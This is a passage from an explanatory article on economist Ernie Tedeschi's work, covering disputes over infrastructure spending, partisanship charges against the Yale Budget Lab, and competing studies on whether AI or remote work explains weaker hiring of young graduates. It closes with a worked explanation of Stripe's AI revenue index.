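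Tedeschi and Van Nostrand also looked for evidence that needs no deflator. The length of federally aided highways, measured in lane-miles (a mile of four-lane road counts as four), grew more in 2022 than in 2018, 2020 or 2021, though not more than in 2019. This is weak evidence about the infrastructure law, which Congress passed in November 2021, because highways take years to build and repairs add no lane-miles. They also measured major roads in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-edited map, and found more growth in each year from 2022 to 2024 than in any year from 2014 to 2019. Some of that growth may come from volunteers adding or reclassifying roads that already existed.

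Contracts and employment are better checks on recent work. Black said that the number of state and local contract awards had increased significantly and that highway and bridge contractors had added 35,600 jobs since 2021. These firms probably wouldn't hire so many people while building less, unless each worker now gets less done. Highway investment therefore seems unlikely to have fallen, but the 11% increase is probably too high if contractors' profits also grew.

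Jared Bernstein, Biden's last CEA chair, sided with Tedeschi and Van Nostrand in *Furman's Bidenomics Critique*, which he wrote as econjared, but conceded that using an outlier index did not make Furman wrong. Bernstein, Tedeschi and Van Nostrand had all worked for the administration Furman was criticising, while Furman was himself a Democrat.

### The charge that the lab is partisan

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the lab is "not nonpartisan". The Pinpoint Policy Institute counted nine people with ties to the Obama or Biden administrations, including the three founders, among the lab's 18 listed staff.

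The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, added up political donations by the lab's staff and advisory board in *Yale's 'Nonpartisan' Budget Lab Was Founded By Biden Officials*. It found 337 donations to liberal candidates or causes, worth $102,675, and two, worth $500, to an anti-Trump group led by the Republican Liz Cheney. Tedeschi had made one federal donation, to Kamala Harris's fundraising committee in 2024. The site also reported that Democrats in Congress often use the lab's work. Senator Elizabeth Warren commissioned research from the lab on funding for the tax authorities, and the lab published a largely favourable analysis of a tax bill by Senator Cory Booker the day after he released the text.

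The lab did not comment on the article. It generally answers such charges by pointing to its public methods and code. Gimbel told Yale Alumni Magazine that the lab aims to change how people evaluate policies and that readers can weigh the results by their own values. The lab's advisory board also includes people with differing views, among them Furman, whose attack on Biden's record Tedeschi disputed, and Gregory Mankiw, who chaired the CEA under President George W. Bush but later donated to Biden's campaign.

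Critics can use the lab's open code to find mistakes or try different assumptions. Open code is less useful for guarding against bias in the choice of subjects, and the quick analysis of Booker's bill and the research for Warren are fair grounds for that concern. On tariffs, however, the lab's estimate can be compared directly with one from the Tax Foundation, which leans conservative. The Tax Foundation estimates that tariffs will cost households an average of $820 in 2026, compared with the lab's $1,100. Part of the gap is probably due to timing, because the Tax Foundation's figure covers all of 2026, including months when rates were lower, while the lab's is for the rates in force in the autumn.

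## AI, young workers and software revenue: his statements and studies

### Layoffs and over-hiring

On 29 October 2025, as a varied group of American companies announced layoffs, Tedeschi (2025) wrote on Bluesky that he was open to AI having "a nonzero effect on the labor market". But he thought the main cause of the layoffs was more likely that companies were correcting for over-hiring after the pandemic. If AI had been the main cause, the cuts should have been concentrated in firms whose work it could do.

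Tedeschi had made a similar argument about unemployment two weeks earlier. Economists give each occupation an AI exposure score, based on how many of its tasks AI could do or is already used for. Tedeschi found that unemployment over the previous two years had risen most in the occupations with the highest and lowest scores. AI might explain the rise among the most exposed workers, but it was unlikely to explain the rise among the least exposed. He concluded that AI was clearly not the only cause and that the labour market might be weak generally.

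In the same thread he cited *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, an October 2025 Budget Lab report by Gimbel, Kinder, Kendall and Lee. They found that the mix of occupations had recently changed about as much as it did when personal computers and the internet arrived. That makes a sudden upheaval unlikely, but such a broad measure could miss a slump in entry-level hiring because beginners are a small share of most occupations.

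He also thought people were overstating how much AI investment had added to growth. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 1.6% in the first half of 2025, and spending on software, information equipment and data centres seemed to account for 1.3 percentage points of that. But much of the equipment was imported, and GDP counts only what is produced in the country. After subtracting imports, Tedeschi put the contribution at about 0.5 points. He called that still big but "just enough to offset tariffs".

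### Productivity and bad timing

At Stripe's 2026 conference, Tedeschi asked three economists why AI had not yet shown up in the productivity data. He said output per worker in the business sector grew 2.2% in 2025, compared with 4% in 1999, during the dot-com boom. Total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital, grew 0.8%, compared with roughly 2% in 1999.

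The boom year is a demanding comparison because businesses had by then been buying desktop computers for well over a decade. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia, one of the panellists, replied that the gains from computers took about 20 years to appear in full. Even if AI spread five times as fast, he said, its gains would take about four years, or until the end of 2026, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

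When the discussion turned to jobs, Tedeschi took up another of Halperin's points, that ChatGPT came out in the same year the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. He added the "Great Resignation", when unusually many people changed jobs, the after-effects of the pandemic, and more recent tariffs and changes in immigration policy. Economists can't put one country into recession and compare it with another, he said, so they have to rely on natural experiments. AI's arrival is a poor natural experiment because so many other shocks happened around the same time.

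### Young graduates and working from home

In November 2026, Tedeschi tried to separate the effects of AI from those of one of the other changes, the spread of remote work, in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market* (Tedeschi 2026). He looked at people aged 22 to 26 with a bachelor's degree. In September 2026, 88% of them had a job, a full percentage point lower than three years earlier and nearly a point and a half lower than just before the pandemic. Their unemployment rate had risen from around 4% before the pandemic to almost 6% at the end of 2025, though it seemed to be coming down again. The typical unemployed graduate had been looking for work for 12 weeks, a third longer than a few years before.

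Tedeschi took seriously the possibility that AI might be having an effect, but gave two reasons not to blame it for all of this. One was the overlapping shocks he had described at the conference. The other was that young people without degrees were also struggling, although fewer of them work in jobs exposed to AI. Their employment rate had fallen slightly more than young graduates' since December 2019, while the rates for people aged 30 to 49 had fully recovered, both with and without a degree.

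Remote work could hurt young people especially, because they learn much of a job from the colleagues around them. An employer filling a remote position therefore has a reason to choose someone who needs less training. Young people may also want remote jobs less than older people do. Tedeschi noted that working from home has helped disabled and older people find work, and said this substantial benefit should not be dismissed.

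To test the idea, he used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. For each occupation, he compared the change in employment among young graduates with the change among mid-career workers from 2023, when young graduates' employment peaked, to the latest 12 months. In his example, an occupation's employment-population ratio falls 10% for young graduates and 4% for mid-career workers, which he counts as a relative decline of six percentage points. For instance, these would be the declines in accounting if the number working in it fell from 50 to 45 per 1,000 young graduates and from 25 to 24 per 1,000 mid-career workers.

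Subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affects both groups equally. If high interest rates reduced accounting jobs by 4% at every age, the subtraction removes that 4% and leaves the six points. Declines like this should be largest in occupations where people often work from home if remote work is the cause, and in the occupations most exposed to AI if AI is the cause. Tedeschi concluded that working from home had a strong effect on young graduates and that AI had a weaker one.

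Starting the comparison in 2023 causes some difficulty, because employment measured from a peak is likely to fall whatever the cause. Remote work also rose most sharply in 2020, three years before his comparison begins, whereas AI use was growing throughout the period. Remote work could still explain a later decline if, for instance, employers hired beginners for remote jobs during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022 and only later found them hard to train.

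### Support from other studies

Economists at the New York Fed and two universities had already reached a similar conclusion. In the post *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel (2026), with Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, estimated that remote work explained 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. In occupations people can do from home, the unemployment rate rose by almost a percentage point for young graduates and fell slightly for older ones. In other occupations, the gap between young and old widened in 2020 but soon closed again. The pattern persisted when the researchers held AI exposure constant.

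They also had records from a Fortune 500 company that help explain why. Employees who sat beside their teammates received more feedback than those who sat a short distance away, and the youngest lost the most feedback when seated apart. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and resumed hiring them after the offices reopened, except for teams spread across several locations. This is good evidence of how remote work can discourage employers from hiring young applicants, though it comes from one company. The 64% estimate only covers the period through 2024, so it can't rule out a larger role for the more capable AI models of 2025 and 2026.

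Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used CPS data through August 2026 to study graduates aged 22 to 25. They looked at June, July and August, when new graduates look for their first jobs and the group's unemployment rate is normally nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate in summer 2026 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points but did not change the result. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence of a link between unemployment in 2026 and how easily people in an occupation can work remotely.

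The CPS surveys few recent graduates each month, so sampling noise could hide a modest effect. An unemployment rate can also fail to reflect changes in the kind of work people find, since a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a restaurant job counts as employed.

### The Stanford payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that show the jobs held by 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and followed employment from November 2022 to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This gap had been 15% in July 2025, and experienced workers showed no comparable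 gap.

The researchers then checked whether remote work could account for this. Before any adjustment, young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for how often job advertisements in each occupation offered remote or hybrid work reduced the gap to 15.2 points, so by this measure remote work explains only about 15% of it. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates, one of the shocks Tedeschi had named at the conference, barely changed the gap (17.8 points). But that measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office jobs.

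Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation has a much larger effect, cutting the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together leaves a gap of 8.0 points, which is not statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, since AI is good at the formal, written knowledge that universities teach. If so, adjusting for education removes some of the effect they are trying to measure. But jobs for graduates may also be scarce for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap or any particular share of it.

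Education also helps reconcile the study with Tedeschi's, which looked only at graduates. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen overall, and that the trend differed little between more and less exposed jobs. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. AI could therefore have had a small effect on the people Tedeschi studied and a larger one on others.

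One of Tedeschi's reasons for not blaming AI for the whole slowdown is that young people without degrees are struggling too. The decline in AI-exposed jobs that need no degree also weakens this argument. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks often have no degree, but AI can do many of their tasks, and few of them can work from home.

His view of layoffs has more support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left those jobs, including through layoffs, had fallen. Tedeschi could be right that AI did not cause most of the October 2025 layoffs, even if it was already making first jobs harder to get.

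Over-hiring is a less convincing explanation for the hiring gap. Employment in the most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic relative to the least exposed, but by November 2022 it had returned to about its 2018 and 2019 level, and it then fell well below that. The gap was also much the same when the researchers excluded technology companies and computer occupations.

The 19% figure probably doesn't apply to the whole country, because ADP's data overrepresent large employers and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources showed similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points). They differed most in education, health and public administration,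 and changes in how the bureau weights its survey may account for part of the difference.

### Why AI and remote work are hard to tell apart

Most jobs that AI can help with involve working at a computer, and so do most jobs that people can do at home. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, reports a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and to remote work, where 1 would be a perfect match. Any attempt to separate the two kinds of exposure depends heavily on exceptions such as receptionists, who are exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, and family therapists, who can work from home but are less exposed to AI.

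The correlation comes from *The Broken Ladder*, a study by Lambert and Schindler, who also favour remote work as the explanation. They used 650 million hiring records from four countries and found that the falling share of early-career workers among new hires was more closely linked to remote work than to AI, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (2026). Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, found no consistent harm to new workers in AI-exposed occupations, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

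Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with the ADP records. Unlike Lambert and Schindler, they found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and classified people as junior by their role rather than their age.

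Both sides can cite the timing. Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have caused that initial decline. But the gap in the payroll data was still widening in June 2026, more than six years after the shift to remote work began. Remote work alone doesn't easily explain that, because workers aged 22 to 25 leave the age group within four years, and the effect of a one-off drop in hiring should have faded by then.

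### Revenue at AI and software companies

At Stripe, Tedeschi has also measured the revenue of AI companies, after first studying ordinary software companies. Shares in software companies fell sharply in early 2026 because investors feared that AI would replace the companies' products. The sell-off became known as the "SaaSpocalypse", after SaaS, or software as a service, which customers rent online. In September he published an index of payments to these businesses through Stripe and found that their revenue growth had sped up.

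The Stripe AI Index followed on 19 November. It covers nearly 20,000 businesses a week whose main product depends on AI, such as coding assistants and image generators, and generally excludes conventional companies that add an AI feature. In the year to 8 November, the AI index rose 103% and the software index rose 33%. Median growth was lower, at 41% for AI companies and 15% for software companies. Tedeschi also reported signs of cooling. Over the latest 13 weeks, the AI index grew at an annualized rate of about 80%, down from 140% a few months earlier.

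Each week's change in the index combines two ratios:

ratio 1 = this week's payments to businesses active last week ÷ their payments last week

ratio 2 = this week's payments to businesses active this week ÷ their payments last week

change in the index = √(ratio 1 × ratio 2)

In an invented example with three businesses, payments to A rise from $100 last week to $110 this week, payments to B fall from $100 to nothing, and payments to C rise from nothing to $50. A and B were active last week, so ratio 1 is 110 ÷ 200, or 0.55. A and C are active this week, so ratio 2 is 160 ÷ 100, or 1.6. The square root of 0.55 × 1.6 is about 0.94, so the index falls by 6%. Only A has payments in both weeks, which the median requires, so the median is 1.10, a rise of 10%.

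Using both ratios prevents a business that disappears for a week from permanently distorting the index. If business A receives $100 every week and business B receives $100, then nothing, then $100, the index drops from 1 to 0.71 and returns exactly to 1. With either ratio alone, the index would end too low or too high.

The example leaves out a rule that no business may make up more than 5% of payments in any week, which keeps a single large business from dominating the index. It also leaves out the adjustments for seasonal patterns and short-term noise, which may lead Stripe to revise the published figures later.

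Tedeschi read the gap between 103% and 41% as a sign that larger businesses were doing better. That may be true, but a reader, Henry Zhang, pointed out in a comment that the two figures account for new and departing businesses differently. If C had received $150 in the example, the index would have risen by about 20%, even though A, the only business active in both weeks, grew no faster. The median would still have risen by 10%. Separate figures for established and new businesses would show how much of the gap is related to size.

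The index measures payments but not costs or profits. An AI company that spends $12 on computing for every $10 it earns adds as much to the index as a profitable company with the same sales. The index also doesn't adjust for inflation or include payments through other processors, so a company that moves its billing to Stripe from a competitor can appear to be growing. Stripe earns money from the businesses it measures, though Tedeschi published the lower median and the recent slowdown alongside the 103%.
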